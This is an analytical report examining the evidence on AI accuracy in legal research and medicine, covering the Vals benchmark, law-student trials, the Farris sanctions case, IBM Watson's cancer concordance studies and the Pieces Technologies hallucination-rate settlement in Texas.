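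The winning margins in the Vals report are hard to reconcile with its scores. Vals states that the AI tools beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, their average margin was 9 points. These figures would put the tools about 21 points ahead overall, whereas the reported scores put them 5 to 9 points ahead. Vals may have calculated the margins in some other way, but the 31-point figure should not be quoted as the typical advantage.

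LawNext reports that the largest legal research companies, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, did not take part in the Vals test and gave no reason. vLex, which then made Vincent AI, agreed to take part but withdrew before publication, saying that the test did not suit enterprise tools. Vals lets every vendor do this, so a company that expects a poor result can keep it from being published. At least one participant is also a Vals customer. The results are therefore weak evidence about the products most lawyers use, though they are good evidence about the four tested.

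Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) adds that the test allowed no follow-up questions, although lawyers normally refine their searches. The test therefore probably understates what a skilled user can get from the tools.

The tools answered in seconds or minutes, while the lawyers took about 23 minutes per question. But a lawyer still has to check an AI answer before relying on it. If the answer cites six cases, checking them at four minutes each takes 24 minutes, which cancels the time saved. Clio claims that a lawyer with links to the sources can often check a statement in seconds. That is plausible for confirming that a quotation exists, but it takes longer to establish what a case decided and whether it is still good law.

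### Randomised trials with law students

Tests of software alone cannot show whether people do better work with it. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial to test this, in which law students did realistic legal tasks with or without GPT-4. The model made them much faster but improved the quality of their work only slightly and inconsistently.

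Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, tested two newer tools: Vincent AI, which retrieves legal sources, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that works through a problem before answering. Each student completed six assignments, two with Vincent AI, two with o1-preview and two without AI. Three groups of students used the tools in different orders, so each assignment was done under all three conditions. Law professors scored the work from 1 to 7 on accuracy, analysis, organisation, clarity and professionalism.

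In the published article, the tools raised productivity by 50% to 130% on five of the six assignments. An early 2025 working paper gave different ranges, which *AI-Powered Lawyering* summarises as 38–115% for Vincent AI and 34–140% for o1-preview. The sample also grew, from 127 students in the working paper, according to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), to 137 in the published version, according to Clio. The extra students may explain part of the change in the results. Schwarcz and colleagues had already adopted the 50–130% range in a later 2025 draft, so the older figures are superseded.

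"Productivity" needs some explanation. Barry and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks*, the trial's entry in a public registry, define it as:

Productivity = average quality score ÷ minutes taken

A student whose score rises from 4 to 4.4 and whose time falls from 100 minutes to 75 becomes 47% more productive by this measure. The students reported their own times. The measure also treats a score of 4 as twice as good as a 2, which is a strong assumption for a grading scale.

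The productivity measure can also give larger figures than the changes in time and quality suggest. In the working paper, Vincent AI cut the time by at most 37% and raised quality by at most 15%. Together, those changes would raise productivity by 83%, but the reported maximum was 115%. The gap probably arises because the researchers calculated productivity for each student before averaging, so a few students who finished very quickly could raise the average a lot. The separate figures for time and quality are easier to interpret and are substantial, but they do not support Clio's claim that AI can "compress hours of work into minutes".

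The quality gains reported in the working paper came mainly from clearer, better organised and more professional writing. Evidence that either tool improved accuracy was mixed, although o1-preview deepened the legal analysis in three assignments. Students' work contained 3 hallucinations with Vincent AI and 11 with o1-preview. The Vincent AI count was about the same as without AI, but three errors are too few to show that the tool is as safe as working without it.

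Two law firms and the two universities involved paid for the trial, while OpenAI and vLex provided free access to their tools. The researchers registered the trial in December 2024, about six weeks after it ended, so the registry entry cannot prove that they chose their measures in advance.

A further trial tested whether AI weakens students' own reasoning. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* describes how Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz gave about 100 students a series of tasks on an unfamiliar area of property law. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, sets out the stages:

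| Task | Time limit | Who used AI (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| Write a memo combining five sources into one rule | 75 minutes | One group |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions from memory | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Both groups |

The students who used AI for the first memo did 50% to 70% better on it and finished sooner. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, they did not understand the law less well afterwards, and they did better when applying the rule without AI. Schwarcz told Law360 that using AI well "can also make you a better lawyer" (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

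That claim goes further than the trial's design allows, because students could consult their own first memo during the third task, and the AI group had better memos. Their advantage may have come from better notes rather than better reasoning. The trial gives good evidence that using AI does not immediately harm understanding, but it did not test the effects on lawyers who use AI every day for years.

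In the last task, AI often improved weak drafts but sometimes made strong ones worse. This matters in practice because experienced lawyers working in a familiar field usually start with a strong draft. Schwarcz accepts, in Insurance Thought Leadership's *How AI Can Significantly Improve Legal Work* (2026), that correcting AI-assisted work has often taken longer than doing the work directly, especially for highly skilled lawyers, but he still argues that the newer results put cautious firms at a growing disadvantage.

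The trials show only that new lawyers can probably produce a clearer first draft in less time with these tools, at least when given a well-defined task. The students in the trials had no clients, no opponents looking for mistakes, and no judge who might act on a false citation. A trial in law firms would need to measure how much time senior lawyers spend checking the drafts and how many errors still reach a court.

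### *United States v. Farris*

One such failure came before a federal appeals court in 2026. John Farris had pleaded guilty to drug-trafficking charges in Kentucky, and the trial judge found that he had played a leading role, which increased his recommended sentence. Farris appealed that finding. He could not afford a lawyer, so the court paid one, Steven Howe, to represent him.

The Sixth Circuit's *United States v. Farris* (2026) explains how Howe prepared the appeal. One of his staff uploaded documents from the trial court to CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI platform, which produced a first draft. Howe then spent six hours adding to it in the same file. He repeated the process for a second brief, which replied to the prosecution. The judges became suspicious when they saw the first brief's file name, "CoCounsel Skill Results".

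The judges then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited. One was attributed to the official commentary on the sentencing guidelines, and the others to two earlier Sixth Circuit cases. The sources were all real, but the judges could not find similar wording in any relevant authority, so Howe had not simply attached the wrong citation to a genuine quotation.

The brief also misdescribed both cases. It claimed that the court in *Washington* had reversed a longer sentence on similar facts, when the court had upheld it. The court in *Anthony* did overturn an increase, but its reason was a dispute over how to count the people involved. The brief quoted the court as finding no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although the defendant had admitted being a supervisor.

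In February 2026 the court ordered Howe to supply every authority he had cited and to explain who had written the briefs and how he had checked them. He admitted using AI and failing to verify its output, and took full responsibility. He said he was unfamiliar with CoCounsel, which his office had acquired in August 2025, and that he had never been disciplined in his 40-year career.

The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal and removed him from the case. It sent its opinion to the trial court, the Kentucky Bar Association and its own chief judge, who was to consider disciplinary proceedings. It also blocked access to his briefs and appointed a new lawyer to write replacements. The court did not decide whether Farris's sentence was correct, so he had to wait longer for an answer because of errors he had not made.

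CoCounsel was drafting a brief, a task that Magesh and colleagues did not test, and a single incident cannot establish how often it fails. But it does show that a newer product from a major legal publisher could still invent quotations and reverse a holding. It also shows that checking whether cited cases exist is not enough. Every case in the brief was real, and reading the relevant pages of *Washington* and *Anthony* would have exposed both errors.

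The court held the lawyer responsible for checking the AI output, even when the tool comes from a trusted provider, and cited Magesh and colleagues in support. It also criticised Howe for leaving staff to supervise that output. The court did not discuss in its opinion whether Thomson Reuters bore any responsibility.

### How courts punish false citations

The Sixth Circuit had already dealt with misuse of AI in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, another 2026 decision, which its opinion in Howe's case refers to. Other courts have responded less severely. Bobb (2026), in *When AI Hallucinates, Federal Courts Are Drawing Differing Lines on Lawyer Sanctions*, compares *Farris* with *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal that the Seventh Circuit decided four days earlier. The lawyer in *Dec* made fewer false citations, and they concerned only the standard the court should apply in reviewing the decision.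 They did not affect the result, and the lawyer accepted responsibility, so the court issued only a reprimand. Neither court required proof of dishonesty. Bobb attributes the difference in sanctions largely to the harm caused, including the delay to Farris's appeal.

Penalties rose elsewhere during 2026. Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a federal judge in New York ended a case as a sanction, then ordered the lawyer responsible to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations. Clio puts AI-related sanctions in the first quarter of 2026 at $145,000, three-quarters of which came from a single $109,700 penalty in Oregon.

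Clients can also suffer. *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI* (Amir, 2026) describes a judge who removed the lawyers on both sides. AI tools can also invent facts, which can be as damaging as false law. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that ChatGPT invented police testimony in the case.

Training and policies do not always prevent these errors. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired the AI subcommittee of a firm with its own AI policy and over 200 trained staff. After learning that quotations in his filing did not exist, he submitted a correction that removed the quotation marks but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. The court ordered him to pay $2,500 and did not punish the firm.

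### What a count of cases can show

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher, maintains the main list of such decisions. It contained 712 cases in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Vaquill AI, a legal technology company, reports that the list had grown to 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States.

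The database generally includes a case only if a court found, or at least implied, that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It leaves out false citations that nobody noticed and those that a judge noticed but did not mention in a decision. It also covers people other than lawyers. In one entry, Colombia's Supreme Court quashed a judge's order that contained two false quotations.

The count is useful evidence that the problem is widespread and persistent, but it is not an error rate. That would require another number:

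Error rate = AI-assisted filings with false citations ÷ all AI-assisted filings

Nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. If the worldwide total were 200,000, 2,184 cases would be about 1.1% of it. If the total were 20 million, the share would be about 0.01%. If courts had detected only one faulty filing in ten, both percentages would be ten times as high.

For the same reason, growth in the database does not prove that the tools are getting worse. The number of cases roughly tripled in under ten months, but if AI-assisted filings had grown sixfold over that period, the error rate would have halved. Judges and opposing lawyers have also become more alert to false citations, and Charlotin now offers software that detects them.

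### Which lawyers get caught

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the database to examine 114 US cases involving lawyers between June 2023 and October 2025. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were lawyers practising alone, and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Lawyers for plaintiffs were responsible in 56% of the cases and lawyers for defendants in 31%.

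These shares have the same limitation as the total. Small practices make up much of the American legal profession, so they would account for many of the cases even if their lawyers were no more careless than others. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, which make it harder to check every citation. Large firms may have more people to catch errors before filing, but the list includes two firms with more than 1,000 lawyers.

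Only 34 of the cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18, Westlaw tools in six and Lexis tools in three. ChatGPT may appear most often because more lawyers used it, so these counts do not show which tool is safest. Some lawyers also used several tools, and the counts do not show which one produced the false citation.

Pfefferkorn left out another 160 US cases in which people represented themselves. These cases outnumber those involving lawyers, and the litigants often have neither legal training nor a subscription to a legal database. Checking one AI answer with another is risky. Midwest Frontier AI warns that Google's AI search summaries can describe a nonexistent case when given only its citation. In one Indiana case in Charlotin's database, a self-represented plaintiff got the court's permission to file a "Case Law Verification Index", which contained more hallucinations.

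## IBM Watson in cancer care

IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 by beating the best human players of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*. *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson* (Lohr, 2021) reports that IBM ran an advertisement the next day saying it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. The cancer products that followed predate today's large language models, so their results are weak evidence about current software. The products remain the best-known case of a company using a medical system's agreement with doctors as its main evidence that the system works.

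IBM put the Watson name on several cancer products, which are easy to confuse:

| | Oncology Expert Advisor | Watson for Oncology | Watson for Genomics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital involved | MD Anderson, Houston | Memorial Sloan Kettering, New York | University of North Carolina (tested it) |
| Input | Patient records, including doctors' notes | Patient details, often typed in by staff | Genetic changes in a tumour |
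| Output | Patient history, treatments and trials | Graded treatments, with articles | Drugs and trials matching the changes |
| Use | Never in routine care | Sold to hospitals worldwide | Used by the university's expert panel |

### The $62 million project at MD Anderson

MD Anderson Cancer Center began working with IBM on the Oncology Expert Advisor in 2012. It wanted software that could read a patient's records, summarise the history, and suggest approved treatments and clinical trials. The team started with one type of leukaemia, added others and later switched to lung cancer.

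Lynda Chin, who led the project, later said that reading the records had been much harder than anyone expected, because of abbreviations, mistakes and differences in how doctors write. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Address the Knowledge Gaps in Cancer Care* reports how well the software did on past records, using a score called F1 that combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

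The software scored 90–96% on facts such as the diagnosis, but only 63–65% on facts that depend on time, such as the sequence of past treatments. If precision and recall were equal, a score of 64% would mean the software missed 36% of those facts and 36% of the ones it extracted were wrong. Doctors need the sequence because the next drug often depends on which drugs have already failed. The software did much better at suggesting approved treatments, with 99.9% recall and 88% precision. But it based its suggestions on the patient profile it had built, so errors in the profile could lead it to suggest unsuitable treatments.

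Auditors from the University of Texas System, which includes MD Anderson, examined the project in late 2016 and put its cost at $62.1 million. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold* lists a first IBM contract of $2.4 million, $39 million in renewals, and $23 million for the consultancy PwC to write a business plan. These sums add up to slightly more than the auditors' total, so the $39 million probably includes the first contract.

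The auditors looked at how MD Anderson had bought and managed the work, not at the software's scientific or functional capabilities. Xconomy's *UT’s Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project* reports that they criticised Chin for signing contracts without authority, not following IT policies and paying invoices for services that the contractors had not provided. Chin replied that she had signed one document by mistake and that staff had quickly corrected the mistake. She said the contractors had delivered what they were paid for, though the work had changed since the contract was written, and that the project was research, not an ordinary IT purchase.

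The $62.1 million is therefore not evidence that the software gave bad advice. Staff told the auditors that the software's lung cancer recommendations matched those of experts 90% of the time, and IBM called the pilot a success. But the project also produced no evidence that the software helped patients. IBM ended its support in September 2016, and the audit report warned against using the software to treat patients. MD Anderson had also changed its electronic records system, and the software did not work with the new one.

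The planned tests of the software at other hospitals also never happened. In *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, Dinsmore says Chin told the auditors that partner hospitals lacked interest and that security reviews had taken time. He also quotes a contract term requiring MD Anderson to pay IBM about a third of the value it gained, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, if it put the software into full use.

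### Where Watson for Oncology got its recommendations

IBM developed Watson for Oncology separately, with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. In 2016, ecancer's *IBM Watson for Oncology shows high degree of concordance with physician recommendations* described it as able to extract and assess large amounts of data from medical records, including free text. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine on the future role* reports that by the end of 2015 the system had taken in nearly 15 million pages, including more than 200 textbooks and 300 journals. An IBM sales representative said it could identify "even new approaches" to cancer care. A doctor at Jupiter Medical Center in Florida told patients that using it was like getting a worldwide consultation.

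In 2017, the medical news site STAT investigated these claims in a report that Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*. STAT found that the recommendations came from a couple of dozen doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering, who decided which facts about a patient mattered and which treatments the software should recommend based on those facts. The software also searched the literature, some of which the same hospital had selected, and displayed relevant articles beside each recommendation, but it did not derive the recommendations from those articles.

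Reporters watched three of the doctors and five IBM engineers prepare the software for bladder cancer. The doctors had to mark each treatment green (recommended), orange (an alternative) or red (not recommended). They had little evidence for patients whose cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy, but still had to choose a colour. Later sessions were to use records of real patients, but the software was still to learn which treatments the hospital's doctors preferred, not which patients lived longer.

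Because Watson's recommendations and the supporting articles had separate origins, the articles might not fit the patient. Taewoo Kang, a South Korean surgeon, said that for some patients whose cancer had not spread to the lymph nodes, Watson recommended a type of drug that he normally used only when it had. The supporting study showed that the drug worked in patients whose cancer had spread there. Watson could not explain why it had recommended the drug for these patients.

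People also did much of the reading of patient notes. IBM said Watson for Oncology could extract and summarise a good deal of text from records, though a clinician had to verify the result. At Jupiter, a nurse spent about 90 minutes a week typing in patient details. Doctors entered the data by hand in an Indian study and a Chinese study, *Concordance assessment of Watson for Oncology in breast cancer chemotherapy*.

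The design had some merit. Andrew Seidman, one of the lead trainers, called the hospital's influence an "unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience was the next best guide where there were no good trials. Many hospitals would value a New York specialist's opinion, but they needed to know they were buying one, because it might not suit their patients. In South Korea, the national insurance system did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often for breast cancer. The doctors also had to update the software by hand, and the guidelines for advanced lung cancer once changed within a week.

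### Unsafe recommendations in IBM's own slides

In July 2018 STAT reported on slides that Andrew Norden, then deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division, had presented internally a year earlier. According to the trade news site Healthcare Dive, the slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". They also quoted a doctor at Jupiter who said the hospital had bought the product for marketing and could not use it for most cases.

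Morris (2018), in *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds*, says STAT blamed the unsafe recommendations on training that was incomplete because IBM and the hospital's doctors had used hypothetical patients instead of real ones. An earlier STAT report also mentioned real cases, so the training probably involved both. Hypothetical cases are weak preparation for real ones because an invented patient has only the complications its creator thought of.

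IBM called the story "not an accurate or timely representation". It said it had released 11 software updates in the past year, and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients. None of these figures measures how often the advice was right. The published accounts of the slides don't give an error rate either, so the examples could have come from a handful of tests or from thousands.

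According to both news reports, the bad advice had not harmed or killed anyone. This is reassuring about hospitals such as Jupiter, where cancer specialists could reject the advice, but less so about a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists and, according to Scientific American, followed Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time.

IBM described Watson as a complement to doctors, which left them responsible for the final decision. Regulators in the United States and South Korea did not require a clinical trial before IBM sold it. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics, argued that IBM should have had to prove the product safe and effective first. Norden replied that nobody had run a randomised trial of parachutes for paratroopers. But a parachute's benefit is obvious because jumping without one is almost always fatal. Cancer patients get treatment with or without Watson,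 so only a comparison can show whether Watson improves it.

### Agreement with doctors at Manipal Hospitals

IBM relied mainly on concordance, meaning how often Watson's recommendations matched doctors' choices, rather than on trials. The best-known study, *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018), compared Watson's options for 638 breast cancers with the decisions of a tumour board, a panel of specialists, at a Manipal hospital in Bengaluru, India. Several of the researchers, including Norden, worked for IBM.

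The board had made its decisions between 2014 and 2016, and Watson analysed all the cases in 2016. At first, their answers matched in 73% of cases. The board then reconsidered the cases where they differed, without seeing Watson's answers, to allow for new treatments and guidelines. Agreement rose to 90% in the results IBM announced in December 2016 in *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, and to 93% in the published paper. IBM said the increase showed that Watson had kept up with the science.

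There was a good reason to look again, since a doctor in 2014 could not choose a drug approved in 2016. But as Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, points out, the board did not reconsider the cases where it had agreed with Watson. It might have changed its mind about some of those too, so the second comparison could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. The last row below supposes that a full review would have turned 10% of the original agreements into disagreements:

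| | Agreed | Disagreed | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First comparison | 466 | 172 | 73% |
| After review of the disagreements only | 593 | 45 | 93% |
| After a hypothetical review of every case | 546 | 92 | 86% |

The definition of agreement also raised the figure. Watson could mark several treatments "for consideration" as well as those it recommended, and a match with any of them counted as agreement. In the first comparison, the board's choice was among Watson's recommended treatments in only 46% of cases. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) reported almost the same gap, with 46.4% agreement on recommended treatments and 88.4% when those marked "for consideration" were included. A longer list is more likely to include the doctor's choice by chance. A system that listed five of ten plausible treatments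 at random would include it half the time.

Results also depended on where the doctors worked. A Danish hospital found only about 33% agreement and decided not to buy the product. *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence* reports agreement ranging from 56% for cervical cancer to 94% for rectal cancer in one set of past cases from Thailand. Doctors in other countries followed different guidelines and had to consider what patients could afford. Agreement therefore partly measured how closely local practice resembled that of one hospital in New York.

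Even perfect agreement with the Manipal board would not show that patients did better, because using Watson would not change any of the board's decisions. Patients whose cases the board discussed could benefit only if Watson recommended a better treatment and the board adopted it. The study did not follow patients to find out which recommendations were better, or test whether doctors changed their decisions after seeing Watson's advice.

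IBM also interpreted disagreement in Watson's favour. Agreement was only 45% for metastatic breast cancer, which has spread to other parts of the body. IBM said "Watson wasn't wrong" because doctors had often overridden its well-supported recommendations to suit individual patients. That may be true, but if only agreement is treated as evidence of whether Watson is right, no concordance result can count against it.

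Concordance is more relevant for patients who would otherwise not have a specialist. S. P. Somashekhar, who led the Manipal study, said that for every case his board discussed, there were five it had no time for. Software that reliably reproduced the board's decisions could help those patients. But the study did not test this use either, because two trained cancer doctors read the records and entered the data. As Coiera notes, they may have done the harder part of the work. A general doctor in a small hospital might enter the same case differently, and the study did not measure whether even the two specialists would have entered it the same way.

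Somashekhar said Watson did in seconds what took 20 doctors more than a week, but that figure leaves out the time people spent reading the records and entering the data.

### The genomics study in North Carolina

The evidence for Watson for Genomics was more favourable. This product was closer to what IBM had advertised because its suggestions did depend on published research. Staff uploaded the type of cancer and a list of genetic changes in the tumour, so the software did not have to interpret doctors' notes. It identified changes that were probably harmful, used information extracted from the literature to find drugs that might target them, and looked for clinical trials that were recruiting patients.

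In *Enhancing Next-Generation Sequencing-Guided Cancer Care Through Cognitive Computing*, Patel, Michelini and colleagues tested Watson on 1,018 past cases at the University of North Carolina that a panel of experts had already reviewed. Many of the researchers worked for IBM. The software flagged every genetic change that the panel had considered useful for guiding treatment, and found further changes of this kind in 323 patients (32%). It took about three minutes per case.

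Few of those patients could still benefit. Of the 323, 145 had no sign of cancer, 98 had died, and 33 had left the study or lost contact with it. The other 47, or 4.6% of all patients in the study, had active disease and might have needed further treatment. The researchers reported the findings to the patients' doctors, but knew of no patient who then joined a trial the software had identified.

For 283 of the 323 patients, the new finding was that they might qualify for a trial. Nobody yet knew whether the treatment would work for them, as Patel and colleagues acknowledge. Before the study appeared, IBM's *As Seen On 60 Minutes*, written by the director of the university's cancer centre, said that one-third of patients "potentially had more options". That was accurate only if "options" included trials that many of them could no longer join.

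All the extra findings came from eight genes that were not on the panel's list, and a university committee later approved seven of them. Adding those seven genes to the list would arguably have achieved the same result without Watson, but Patel and colleagues reply that the list needs constant updating. In nearly a quarter of the 323 patients, the finding depended on a trial that had opened less than a month before the software analysed the cases.

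Those trials also made the comparison somewhat unfair, because the panel had finished its reviews six months earlier and could not have known about them. But all eight genes were still missing from the panel's list when the software ran, so the delay does not fully explain the difference. The study is good evidence that software can help experts keep up with new research on tumour genes, but it did not measure whether patients received better treatment or lived longer.

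### Withdrawal and sale

Hospitals had reasons to drop Watson for Oncology even if they found some of its advice useful. IBM charged $200 to $1,000 per patient, depending on how many products a hospital bought, and linking the software to electronic records cost extra. The trade magazine MM+M reported that more than a dozen IBM partners and clients had stopped or cut back their Watson cancer projects by 2018. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that IBM was considering selling its health division, Watson Health, which brought in nearly $1 billion a year but did not make a profit.

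IBM withdrew Watson for Oncology from sale. In 2022 it sold Watson Health's data and analytics business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, which renamed it Merative.

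## AI summaries of hospital records and the Pieces Technologies settlement

IBM's main evidence for Watson was how often it agreed with doctors. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises hospital records, instead advertised an error rate of fewer than one "severe hallucination" per 100,000. An error rate is more useful to a hospital than an agreement rate, provided the hospital knows what the company counted and how. In 2024 the attorney general of Texas, Ken Paxton, concluded that the advertised rate was probably wrong.

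### What Pieces sold to hospitals

Pieces Technologies' software worked inside the electronic health record, which holds a patient's notes, test results and prescriptions. According to Healthcare Dive, it summarised patients' care, drafted progress notes and tracked what was delaying their discharge. A doctor taking over a ward could read a short summary instead of a week of notes. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024.

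Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* quotes Pieces' promise that its software would write notes for doctors and nurses "so they don't have to". Pieces also advertised "highly tuned adversarial AI" and "board-certified clinician oversight" as safeguards, according to Quarles' *Texas attorney general obtains settlement of alleged false and misleading statements*. A company spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that, under these safeguards, a second AI system compared randomly selected summaries with the medical records and flagged any that might contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviewed and corrected the flagged summaries.

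As described, this process would not count a severe hallucination that the second system failed to flag, because no physician would read that summary. If the system missed half of all severe hallucinations, the true rate would be double the measured one. The remedy, as in document review, is for physicians to also read a random sample of the summaries that the system did not flag.

### The agreement with Texas

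Texas Attorney General Paxton announced the agreement in September 2024. His press release alleges that Pieces made deceptive claims about accuracy while at least four major Texas hospitals were sending it patient data in real time. The release calls the advertised figures "likely inaccurate" but gives no corrected rate and no example of a patient harmed by a faulty summary.

Pieces signed a five-year assurance of voluntary compliance, a formal promise to the state, without paying a penalty or admitting wrongdoing. WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* sets out the terms. Whenever Pieces advertises a measure of its software's output, it must either explain what the measure means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers what kinds of data it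 used to train its products, what limitations the products have and how misusing them could harm patients.

Pieces insisted its hallucination rate was accurate. In a statement quoted in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), the company complained that Paxton had misrepresented the agreement, which did not mention the safety of its products. It added that no "industry-wide risk classification system" existed for hallucinations in hospital summaries, so it had spent several years building its own.

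Pieces was right that the field lacked a common standard. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the risk to patients. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), which describes a validated scale for rating AI summaries, appeared four months after the settlement. But the company's argument supports the main term of the agreement, because without a shared standard a hospital cannot interpret "severe" unless the company publishes its definition.

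Neither side publicly stated how many summaries Pieces had checked or how many severe hallucinations it had found, the two numbers that would have done the most to settle the dispute.

### Checking a rate of one in 100,000

Suppose a company checks *n* summaries and finds no severe errors. The true rate could still be above zero, because the sample may have missed the errors by luck. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of finding none in *n* summaries is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

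(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The formula gives these limits:

| Summaries checked without finding a severe error | Highest rate consistent with the result |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

To support its claim in this way, Pieces would have had to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations, or about 474,000 if it found one. It had produced enough summaries, but at ten minutes each, 300,000 checks would take one doctor 50,000 hours, or about 28 years of full-time work. The sample would also have to be random, and Pieces would have to start again after a major change to the software, since the old results might not apply to the new version.

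An AI checker can greatly reduce the amount that doctors have to read, but the company's claim then depends on how many severe hallucinations the checker misses. At a rate of one per 100,000, a set of 300,000 summaries would contain about three, which is too few to test the checker. The company would have to plant errors and show that the checker finds nearly all of them.

Even if the true rate of severe errors were one in 100,000 summaries, about 54 of the 5.4 million summaries would contain one.

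### How the definition changes the rate

Pieces advertised a severe hallucination rate of one per 100,000, with no unit as Texas quoted it. The company sampled whole summaries, so it probably meant one per 100,000 summaries. If it meant sentences, and a typical summary had 29 of them, the rate would be about one per 3,400 summaries.

The results of Asgari and colleagues, who checked GPT-4's notes of primary care consultations sentence by sentence, show how much the unit matters. They published rates per sentence, and their counts also give the number of errors per 100 notes:

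| | Rate per sentence | Errors per 100 notes |
|---|---|---|
| All hallucinations | 1.47% of note sentences | 42 |
| Major hallucinations | 0.65% of note sentences | 19 |
| All omissions | 3.45% of transcript sentences | 380 |
| Major omissions | 0.58% of transcript sentences | 64 |

A hospital told that 0.65% of sentences contain a major hallucination might not realise that this means about one for every five notes. Studies also seem to disagree partly because some count sentences and others count documents. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (Kornblith, 2025) reports hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits. That figure is nearly 30 times the per-sentence rate of 1.47%, but the two results are similar when both are measured per document.

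The definition of "severe" matters just as much. Asgari and colleagues called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. Kornblith used a harm scale that went up to 7, where 4 meant potential for permanent harm. The average error scored 0.57, and three scored 4 or more. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each summarised the 100 visits, so if the three errors came from all 200 summaries, the rate was 1.5 per 100 summaries. That is less than a tenth of the rate of major hallucinations in Asgari's study, although the patients and documents also differed.

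It is also 1,500 times the rate Pieces advertised. Pieces could still be right, because it used different software and its own definition of "severe". But an improvement that large would need stronger evidence than a few hundred clean summaries.

Finally, a hallucination rate doesn't count omissions. Lin and colleagues used software to list the ten most likely omissions from each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, then had two clinicians review them. In 24 of the 25 summaries, both clinicians confirmed at least one omission that mattered to the patient's care. On average, at least one clinician confirmed 5.6 omissions per summary and both confirmed 2.8, so the count depends heavily on who is judging.

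An AI checker built on GPT-5-mini did worse on the same summaries, finding an omission that both clinicians confirmed in only 12 of the 25. A company could therefore truthfully report no hallucinations in a set of summaries even if nearly all of them lacked something important, and its own AI checker might not reveal the omissions.

### Better instructions and small samples

Asgari and colleagues also showed that developers can reduce errors by changing a model's instructions. In one series of tests, they added rules such as recording every important negative finding ("no fever") and always stating whether the patient had drug allergies. Major omissions fell from 61 to zero in 25 notes, while total hallucinations fell from four to three. Another set of instructions produced one major hallucination and ten major omissions.

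Finding no major omissions is impressive, but 25 notes is a very small sample. By the 3 ÷ *n* rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 12% of notes. The researchers also reused the same 25 mock consultations as they revised the instructions, so they may have partly fitted the instructions to those cases. Their employer, Tortus AI, sells software of this kind.

The researchers concluded that their best versions made fewer errors than people do. They based this on an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. In their own comparison, however, clinicians' notes contained slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's. The evidence that careful instructions help is therefore stronger than the evidence that the model outperforms doctors.

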